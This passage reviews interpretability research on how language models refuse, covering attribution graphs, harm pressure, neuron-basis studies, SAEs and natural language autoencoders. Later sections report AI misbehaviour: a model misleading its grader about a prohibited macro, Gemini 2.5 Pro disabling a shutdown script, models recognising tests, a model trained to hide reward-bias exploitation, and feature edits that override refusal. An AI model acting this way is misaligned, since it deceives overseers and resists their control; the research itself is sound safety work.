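The boundaries between the last three groups are fuzzy. Another group responds to the user-assistant conversation format. The graph also contains features for warning the user, which the assistant and refusal features inhibit. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that post-training pushed the model so strongly towards its standard apology that it suppresses an otherwise appropriate warning.

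They tested this account in the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time.

| Features suppressed | Reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the products | Writes the advertisement and adds a warning later |
| Harmful request | Writes something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Conversation format | Warns the user immediately instead of refusing |

All three edits stop the standard refusal, so counting refusals alone would not distinguish them. The circuit explains why the replies differ, which a refusal direction could not. Suppressing the danger features removes the reason both to refuse and to warn. Suppressing the harmful-request features leaves the model's knowledge of the danger in place, and the model mentions the danger in its reply.

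However, the edits were strong. The researchers set the features to minus two or minus three times their original values, and these features are never negative naturally. By Che and Li's standard, this is good evidence of control but weaker evidence that the model relies on the features as much as the graph implies. Part of the agreement between the graph and the tests is also automatic, because the editing method holds earlier features at values consistent with the graph. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the model's replies. They had chosen their labels and groups before running these tests, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

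One prompt can't show that Haiku handles other harms in the same way. To look for a general pattern, the researchers used the transcoder's global weights, which estimate how strongly features affect one another across prompts. They found features for assassination, criminals and blackmail among the inputs to a general harmful-request feature. The specific features were active mainly in ordinary documents, while the general one was active mainly when a user made a harmful request. From this, they hypothesized that finetuning links existing concepts of harm together.

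They also built graphs for 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusal. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these were strongly connected to one another in the global weights. Their write directions formed several loose clusters, which suggests a more complicated mechanism than a yes-or-no classifier along one direction. This fits the concept cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found in open models. Harmful-request features also often activate on the line breaks between the request and the reply, close to where Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction.

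### Refusing by default

Haiku also declines questions it can't answer, through a circuit with a different structure. Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is obscure, and the model apologised and said it had no definite record of him. In the graph, the features that mark a conversation with a user directly activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers.

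A search for features that are more active on refused questions could miss this mechanism, because what matters is partly that something else is inactive. An invented example shows the consequence. Suppose the model declines whenever this total is above zero:

5 (default) + 2 (if the name is unfamiliar) − 8 (if the answer is known)

The total is 7 for Batkin and −3 for Jordan. Switching on the unfamiliar-name feature for Jordan raises his total only to −1, so the model still answers. Switching on the known-answer feature for Batkin lowers his total to −1, and the model makes up a sport.

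The experiments on Haiku gave much the same result. Activating the known-answer features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, while activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. This could also help explain why Che and Li found such a weak effect when they raised an unknown-entity latent in Gemma. But if Gemma worked like the example, its known-entity latent should have had a strong effect, and they found no clear one. Even in Haiku, the edits had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activations, which the researchers take as a sign that they identified only part of the mechanism.

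The same circuit may explain how one false answer arose. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known one that he didn't write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. A monitor that only checked the "can't answer" features would detect their low activity, but not that the model had treated a familiar name as a known answer.

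### What the graphs leave out

These examples come from the roughly one-quarter of prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight. Lindsey and colleagues say that once a graph exists, a trained person can often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, with further time for testing. At that rate, studying every refusal carefully would be impractical even if the method always worked.

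For refusal, the most important thing a graph leaves out is probably why attention heads attend to one token and not another. The graph shows what information the heads moved between tokens, but it takes the attention patterns as given. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that their graph for the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is" missed a crucial interaction, which seemed to work by changing where heads attended.

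Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, so if a model complies with a harmful request, the graph doesn't explain why the refusal features were inactive. The graphs also contain uninterpreted error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that the features don't capture.

A further risk is that researchers can find a convincing explanation for almost any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that interpretability methods, including causal ones, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish, because it ran many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against meaningful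 alternatives. Grouping a refusal graph by hand involves many choices, so it would be useful to know how often the same procedure yields an equally tidy graph for a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

Haiku's graphs have one advantage over the random networks in that they predicted how particular edits would change the text of a reply. The explanation of the bleach-and-ammonia case is therefore unlikely to be pure invention. But those predictions do little to support inferences from a graph in which nothing looks wrong. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

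### Wrong answers under harm pressure

A later study of Haiku, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), examined the attention step that the graphs leave out. Its contributors ask readers to treat it as preliminary work. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and Haiku answered them all correctly. When they preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. They call this effect harm pressure.

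Guessing between two options would give about the same accuracy. If the model had systematically chosen the wrong answer whenever it detected harmful intent, accuracy would have been close to zero. The result therefore looks more like disruption than a consistent policy of misleading the user, and the internal evidence supports this interpretation.

The researchers considered three ways harm pressure might make the answer wrong. It might change which option the model represents as correct. It might leave that representation intact but reverse the choice near the output. Or it might interfere in between, when attention heads carry the chosen option forward.

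A feature for correct answers helped to rule out the first possibility, because under harm pressure it was still more active on the correct option in about 93 per cent of cases. However, the attention heads that normally select the answer no longer attended reliably to the correct option. This ruled out a late reversal, because the failure had already occurred at the heads.

An attention head compares a query, computed at the token that is gathering information, with a key, computed at each token it could draw on. A higher score means more attention. The researchers broke the score down into pairs of features, roughly as follows:

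score = sum over all pairs of (value of query feature i) × (value of key feature j) × (interaction of i and j)

The interaction depends on the head's weights, and a negative interaction lowers the score. Normally, a query feature for "a multiple-choice answer is needed" interacts positively with the correct-answer feature. Under harm pressure, a second query feature becomes active. The researchers call it "refuse and redirect" because, on ordinary text, it responds when the model detects harm and offers an alternative.

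This feature interacted with features that detect harmful phrases, and that interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Its interaction with the correct-answer feature was negligible, although one might expect it to act against that feature.

An invented set of scores shows how this could produce near-random answers:

| Contribution to attention | Correct option | Wrong option |
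|---|---|---|
| Answer needed × correct answer | +3 | 0 |
| Refuse and redirect × harm detection | −4 | −1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

The correct option loses its lead because the harm-detection feature is more active on it. Removing the refusal feature would leave scores of +3 and 0, so the head would attend to the correct option again. In Haiku, steering against the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Steering only the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is better evidence that the feature acts through attention.

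The example also implies that making the wrong option seem more harmful should help. If its harm penalty changed from −1 to −4, its total would fall to −4 and the correct option would win. When the researchers strengthened the harm-detection feature on the wrong option, accuracy rose to 81 per cent.

The example also implies that weakening the harm-detection feature on the correct option should restore that option's lead, but in Haiku this didn't work consistently. Anthropic suggests that the model may assess harm with several features spread over many layers, so that weakening one of them changes little. Parts of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct also interact with the refusal feature, in ways the researchers haven't worked out.

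Finding the refusal feature was enough to undo most of the harm pressure, and a developer interested only in control could stop there. Explaining the behaviour takes both the feature and the circuit. The feature alone would not show that the model still represented the correct answer, or that the answer got lost in the attention heads. The feature is still needed because a diagram of which heads mattered would not show that a signal associated with refusal was interfering with them.

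Measuring refusal by its wording would miss this behaviour, since a one-letter wrong answer contains no apology. Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered hazardous multiple-choice questions about as accurately whether or not it would usually have refused them in open-ended form. Haiku's response to harm pressure shows that a refusal feature can still affect a multiple-choice answer. The two studies used different models and expressed the harm differently, and either difference could explain the contrast. Post-training is probably involved in Haiku's wrong answers, since its base model stayed 100 per cent accurate under harm pressure.

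Anthropic found signs of similar attention effects when users list symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, and when they ask for a fake invoice. If these findings hold up, "refuse and redirect" could be part of a general way of withholding information. So far, the evidence comes from a few related interactions rather than a test across many kinds of refusal.

### The return to neurons

The Haiku circuits depend on learned dictionaries, so they contain error nodes. Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed unreadable, but in late 2026 several groups argued that this view was too pessimistic. If neurons are readable, a circuit could consist of the model's own neurons, without a substitute network.

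Some earlier results suggested the same. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* located "safety neurons", about 5 per cent of all neurons, by comparing activations and then patching them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used the neurons to trace circuits.

The broader challenge came in October 2026 with Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped produce some of the evidence that made superposition influential, but he now thinks the field misread it. In the standard example, an image model appeared to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons to store it for later use. According to Cammarata, no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, so there is no reason to think the network was storing anything.

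He attributes much of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually takes on cases related to those it already handles. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its inputs look like an arbitrary mixture at the end of training, but its history shows that each was a short step from the last.

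In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. He describes the numbers as a rough indication and cautions that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

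His colleagues at Goodfire followed in November with more systematic tests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept the most active 7.8 per cent of neurons in the experts the router chose and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

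The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuit it took part in, based on what activated the neuron and which later neurons used its output. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model using these descriptions was 95 per cent accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, they reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron.

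Replacing a neuron's values with ones predicted from its description is a more demanding test than using the description to tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text, because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. The second test is fairly easy. A description such as "dangerous chemicals" could pass it without distinguishing a request to make a poison from a request for first aid, even though a refusal can depend on that difference.

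Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that models are easier to understand than people thought. Support from elsewhere is therefore valuable, and two posts written under Anthropic's fellowship programme provided some later that month.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that researchers should look at what a neuron writes as well as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to a question about the author of a Gospel. The questions have little in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes "John", for the program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron's output also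 kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to relate neurons in different parts of a circuit.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in open models. They selected neurons based on the passages that activated them, automatically written descriptions, and each neuron's contribution to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

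That result is useful for someone with no labelled data, but it gives less reason to abandon trained classifiers. It concerns detection and control, neither of which requires a circuit. It also does not show that the neurons that detect harmful text are the ones that make the model refuse.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether Goodfire's sparsity result depends on the model. This larger study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total.

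| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. A small share means one can ignore most of the model on any given token. But a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes a single token would still have to cover 286,000 neurons, even if each had a clear description.

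Goodfire's 7.8 per cent also excludes a shared expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12 per cent were enough to stay within the same loss limit. That is more than 7.8 per cent but still well below the shares needed in the Gemma 3 models.

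Experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. Each expert receives only certain tokens, so a neuron may seem specialised only because its expert receives no others. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has run that check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on token identity.

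This doesn't contradict the claim that individual neurons are readable, because counting how many neurons a model needs doesn't test whether each has one main job. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test that. The count bears on whether understanding individual neurons is enough to understand the whole model. Refusal may depend on far fewer neurons, since most of those a model needs on a token will be doing things like keeping the grammar correct. The Haiku graphs are encouraging because a few dozen features recurred across many refusals. It is not yet known whether neurons would give an equally compact account.

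Average loss is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. If one token in a thousand involved a decision about whether to refuse, and pruning doubled the loss on those tokens alone, the average would rise by only about 0.1 per cent. A model could therefore pass Goodfire's test after losing neurons that its refusals depend on. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a broader form of this objection and asks for tests on malicious prompts, nonsense text and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. They also note that nobody outside the companies knows whether the results carry over to models with secret architectures. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, so size alone may not be the obstacle.

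## Feature-level work on frontier models

By the middle of 2024, researchers had trained feature dictionaries on two commercial models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. This showed that the method was feasible on a frontier model, but not how much of the model a dictionary captured or whether it helped safety researchers more than simpler tools did. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since changed their interpretability teams' goals.

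### What a dictionary costs and leaves out

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (OpenAI, 2024) trained its largest GPT-4 sparse autoencoder (SAE), which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. For each latent, an SAE has one encoder weight and one decoder weight per activation dimension. If GPT-4's activations had 10,000 dimensions (the real number is not public), 16 million latents would need 320 billion weights and would cover only one place in the model. *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (OpenAI, 2024) estimated that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. By the same calculation, a billion latents would need 20 trillion weights.

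To measure what a dictionary misses, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and check how much worse the model predicts text. They often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with activations erased − normal loss)

This score can be high even when the SAE does a lot of damage, because it compares the SAE with erasing the activations, which ruins the model. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.2, and the loss with the activations erased is 13. The SAE recovers 98 per cent of the loss. But if it takes ten times as much training compute to lower the loss from 2.2 to 2.0, the model with the SAE is only as good as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

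In 2024, Bushnaq drew attention to this problem in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* and proposed expressing the error as lost training compute. OpenAI found that passing GPT-4's activations through the SAE reduced its performance to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute, which is about as bad as the invented figure. A commenter in Bushnaq's thread agreed that the loss was real and easy to overlook, but argued that SAEs could still be useful and that researchers should judge them by their performance on practical tasks.

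Larger dictionaries have smaller errors, but the error may never reach zero. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes earlier results in which the best fit was a curve of this form, where *n* is the number of latents:

error = c + a × n^(−b)

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving the constant *c*. Its value is extrapolated from existing dictionaries, so it might be wrong for much larger ones. DeepMind's researchers reported in late 2025 that the error showed no sign of disappearing. They also noted that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so some of the error consists of missing features.

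An SAE's average reconstruction error doesn't show whether the part it misses matters for refusal. It might, since Cui and colleagues found that a suppressed behaviour could return mainly through that error.

### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

The latents an SAE learns depend on the random weights it starts training from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximize the average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

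By this test, two SAEs for an MLP layer in Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 latents, and two for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of their 131,000. The larger dictionary may explain the lower overlap in Llama, because larger dictionaries also overlapped less within Pythia, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models have less stable features.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label was 86.5 per cent accurate at distinguishing passages that activated it from passages that didn't. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features.

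These percentages may overstate the loss. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. The test was more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only the decoder vectors.

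The unstable latents also mattered less. They tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Different runs seemed to cover roughly the same region of activation space with different directions. For example, one SAE might describe a four-dimensional region with the directions

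(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1)

while another uses

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

Both sets cover the whole region, but every direction in the first has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the second. With a threshold of 0.7, no direction in one set would match any in the other.

If refusal latents behave like this, an explanation that names a particular latent might not hold after the dictionary is retrained, although a claim about the region could. Neither study tested refusal latents. Latents for rare kinds of harm may be especially unstable, because the unstable latents in GPT-2 were active less often than the stable ones (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent). Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the latents that reappeared most often, with no apparent loss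 of accuracy. That requires training several SAEs first, which would take a lot of compute for a frontier model. A refusal direction computed from a difference in means avoids this problem because it has no random starting point, though it still depends on the choice of prompts.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

*AxBench* (2025) compares methods for detecting a concept in a model's activations and for steering the model towards it. In the steering test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing the concept into its reply. On two Gemma 2 models, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best and finetuning came second. SAEs were not competitive at steering or detection, while differences in means were among the best detectors. Since a refusal direction is a difference in means, these results favour that simpler kind of feature over SAE features.

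In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that SAEs did nearly as well on the benchmark as LoRA, a form of finetuning that needs relatively little compute, when they chose and labelled latents with a supervised procedure. The earlier results may therefore partly reflect badly chosen or badly labelled latents. But a supervised procedure needs examples of the concept, and someone who has such examples can compute a difference in means without training a dictionary. A finding more favourable to SAEs is that latents chosen using only the interpretation parts of the procedure still had surprisingly strong effects that matched their labels. This is evidence that editing those latents can control a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model relies on them without the edit.

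Google DeepMind's team tested SAEs on a task closer to refusal, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used to train the detector. They expected a classifier built from a few latents to do better on such prompts, presumably because it would rely on meaningful concepts instead of accidents of the training data. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this prediction seems to have been largely false, and that ordinary linear probes on the raw activations did better. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. The researchers mention one possible exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, but even there they did worse on English-only data.

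Detection tests only association, so these results don't rule out that the latents play a part in refusal. They do weaken one practical argument for dictionaries, that a detector built from interpretable features would be more reliable. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as the latents for familiar and unfamiliar names. When researchers already know what they want to study, as they usually do with refusal, the team recommends building a dataset for it.

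### Editing commercial models

The 2024 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet contained safety-related features, including ones for deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. Anthropic showed that changing the activation of some of them could change the model's behaviour. For example, strongly activating a feature for scam emails made the model write one, although it would normally refuse. The researchers often set features to several times their natural maximum, so the results show that these features can control behaviour but give little evidence that the model normally uses them to produce it. The scam email example also shows that an edit can override refusal by activating a feature for the content of the request, without changing a refusal feature.

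In 2025, OpenAI used a dictionary to study emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Its researchers compared GPT-4o's latents before and after finetuning and found several that seemed to represent misaligned personas. A latent for a toxic persona helped to predict which models would misbehave, and steering with it could increase or reduce the misbehaviour, which is evidence of both association and control. The comparison also gave the researchers a reason, independent of steering, to suspect these latents. To show that the model used the latent to produce the misbehaviour, they would have had to measure how much of the misbehaviour disappeared when they set the latent back to its value before finetuning.

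Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without using an SAE dictionary. According to Nanda and colleagues, SAEs did no better.

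This is a clear case of control in a model that was then at the frontier, but how to interpret it depends on what the direction contains. If the direction also contained something related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but don't think it happened. One could check by subtracting the direction in conversations that the model treats as real. If the direction only affects whether the model treats a conversation as a test, subtracting it there should make little difference.

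### Turning activations into text

Anthropic has since developed a method that describes activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applied it to several Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and then reconstructs it approximately, but the compressed form is text.

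An NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives a single residual-stream activation in place of a token and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which is cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If *h* is the activation and *z* is the description, training minimises the average of

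‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. To score the result, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖² / average ‖h − mean activation‖²

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions left out 20 to 40 per cent of the variance.

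This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. Without some preparation, training was unstable and the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first finetuned both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. This finetuning alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The verbaliser therefore began by imitating Claude's guesses, and it may have kept some of Claude's biases.

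The two models might have developed a private code, in which the descriptions don't mean what they appear to mean. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### What the descriptions found

The researchers used the NLA to form hypotheses about odd behaviour in Opus 4.6, then tested them by other means.

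| Behaviour | What the descriptions suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Early training versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language | The model took the user for a native speaker of that language long before it replied | The team found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies |
| The model reported 491 after a rigged tool had returned 492 | It had already worked out 491 and relied on that | An attribution graph showed the model attending more to its earlier answer than to the tool's |
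| Told that even numbers earned a reward, the model gave one when the user asked for an odd number | It knew which answers earned the reward | Editing the description and steering with the result produced more odd numbers |

The language case is the most persuasive because it led the researchers to training examples they had no reason to look for until the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language. However, they didn't edit that belief to see whether the replies changed, so the internal evidence shows only an association. The explanation for the switch comes mostly from the training data.

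The reward case provides evidence that editing a description can be used to control the model's behaviour. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one output from the other. Adding the difference at a single token of the system prompt produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector. Since the edited description didn't name the number to produce, the effect probably came from changing how the model represented the reward.

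They used the same technique on a rhyming couplet that Opus 4.6 normally ends with "rabbit". Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and changing related words too, produced a vector that made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" only about half of the time. The model stopped using "rabbit" when the added vector was at least half as long as the activation.

Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme when the researchers tried a more precise edit, replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description, scaled to the original length. The plan may matter more at another layer, or the model may store it at several tokens. The experiment shows that the direction can control the rhyme, but not that the edited activation is enough to produce the new rhyme. The same replacement did work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan.

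### Whether to believe the descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser generated the name of a source that the text didn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly constant during training. Statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes.

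These rules come from statements about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Statements about what the model believes are harder to check, and they are the ones that matter for safety. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer something that the activation doesn't contain. The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and that the verbaliser may invent the thoughts a researcher is trying to monitor. The activation of an SAE latent is easier to trace because it comes from a short formula, even if the latent's label is wrong.

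The most careful test concerned evaluation awareness. For each transcript, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from the model's reply and had another model grade the description for each. They counted the transcript as aware if any description indicated that the model thought it was being tested. The grader's judgements matched those of two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

Awareness by this measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 sets of evaluations. In seven of the ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from the company's internal use of Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 4 per cent, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so rates just above 5 per cent are weak evidence of awareness.

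Using 50 descriptions also magnifies any errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly indicated awareness and the errors were independent, the measure would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent

of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accordingly recommend the measure for comparing conditions and don't treat it as the probability that the model believes it is in a test.

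The comparisons are good evidence that the descriptions track evaluation awareness. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations tested, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise. The researchers edited the model or the prompts and measured the effect on the descriptions, so these experiments don't show how evaluation awareness affected the model's behaviour.

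The same method suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how its work would be graded. The task instructions prohibited macros in a script, but the model used one and added a variable stating that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, the variable was meant to mislead the grader, although the model never mentioned this in its written output. The descriptions are the only evidence for the motive, so this case is weaker than those with an independent check.

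### A hidden objective with a known answer

Researchers can check explanations of a model that was trained to have a secret, because they already know the secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained on documents about a fictional study. The study described 52 biases shared by the reward models that grade chatbots, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

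The researchers asked an AI agent to find the root cause of the model's behaviour, giving the agent different tools in different runs. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any configuration. They revealed features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of biases in reward models.

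In earlier work, an SAE helped agents succeed only when its training data included the documents about the fictional study. This suggests that the agents used the SAE partly to search for incriminating text. The NLA's training data didn't include the documents, but its two models started as copies of the trained Haiku, so their weights already contained some information about the study. An auditor with access to a real model's weights could make the same kind of copy.

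The result has several limits. The NLA revealed the hidden objective only at a layer just before the middle of the model. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not the general idea, so an auditor who didn't know where to look might have missed it. Agents with an NLA did not find significantly more quirks. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they found the documents almost immediately and the NLA provided no benefit.

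None of the NLA experiments tested whether a model refuses harmful requests because of what the descriptions mention. The method could help researchers form hypotheses about why a model refuses. To test one, they could take a refused request, edit the reason stated in the description, steer the model with the difference between the original and edited descriptions, and measure how much refusal falls. They would still need to compare the edit with natural values before concluding that the model relies on that reason.

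### Why two teams changed their aims

Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind announced in December 2025 that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would concentrate on practical problems. Their main reasons were that models had become more interesting to study, since they now recognise tests, cheat on tasks and sometimes resist being shut down, and that progress towards complete explanations had been disappointing. On the second point, they cite the persistent error in learned dictionaries, the self-repair that makes removal experiments hard to interpret, and the long chains of reasoning and tool use that most existing methods can't handle.

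The team also concludes that it had been measuring the wrong thing. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity, without knowing how accurate a reconstruction had to be for any purpose. It now recommends choosing a task whose result would show whether the research is working, and trying the simplest methods first. One kind of task it accepts is making a prediction from an explanation, and it gives the example of predicting that ablating the refusal direction will stop a model from refusing.

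Their own example of a simple method involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Examining the internals of a model that large took substantial resources, so the team started by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. The team had found an explanation and tested it successfully without identifying any features.

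The decision drew criticism. One commenter argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that nobody can predict their uses. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that research on model internals takes more resources but has to beat less demanding methods on the same tasks, so work that improves understanding without outperforming those methods will disappear. This seems a real risk for refusal, since monitors that read a model's activations have sometimes detected harmful requests no better than the model's own refusals do. If detection were the only test, researchers might abandon explanations that would have shown when the refusals fail. However, DeepMind's team doesn't oppose ambitious research, but wants researchers to judge it by whether it leads to correct predictions or useful results.

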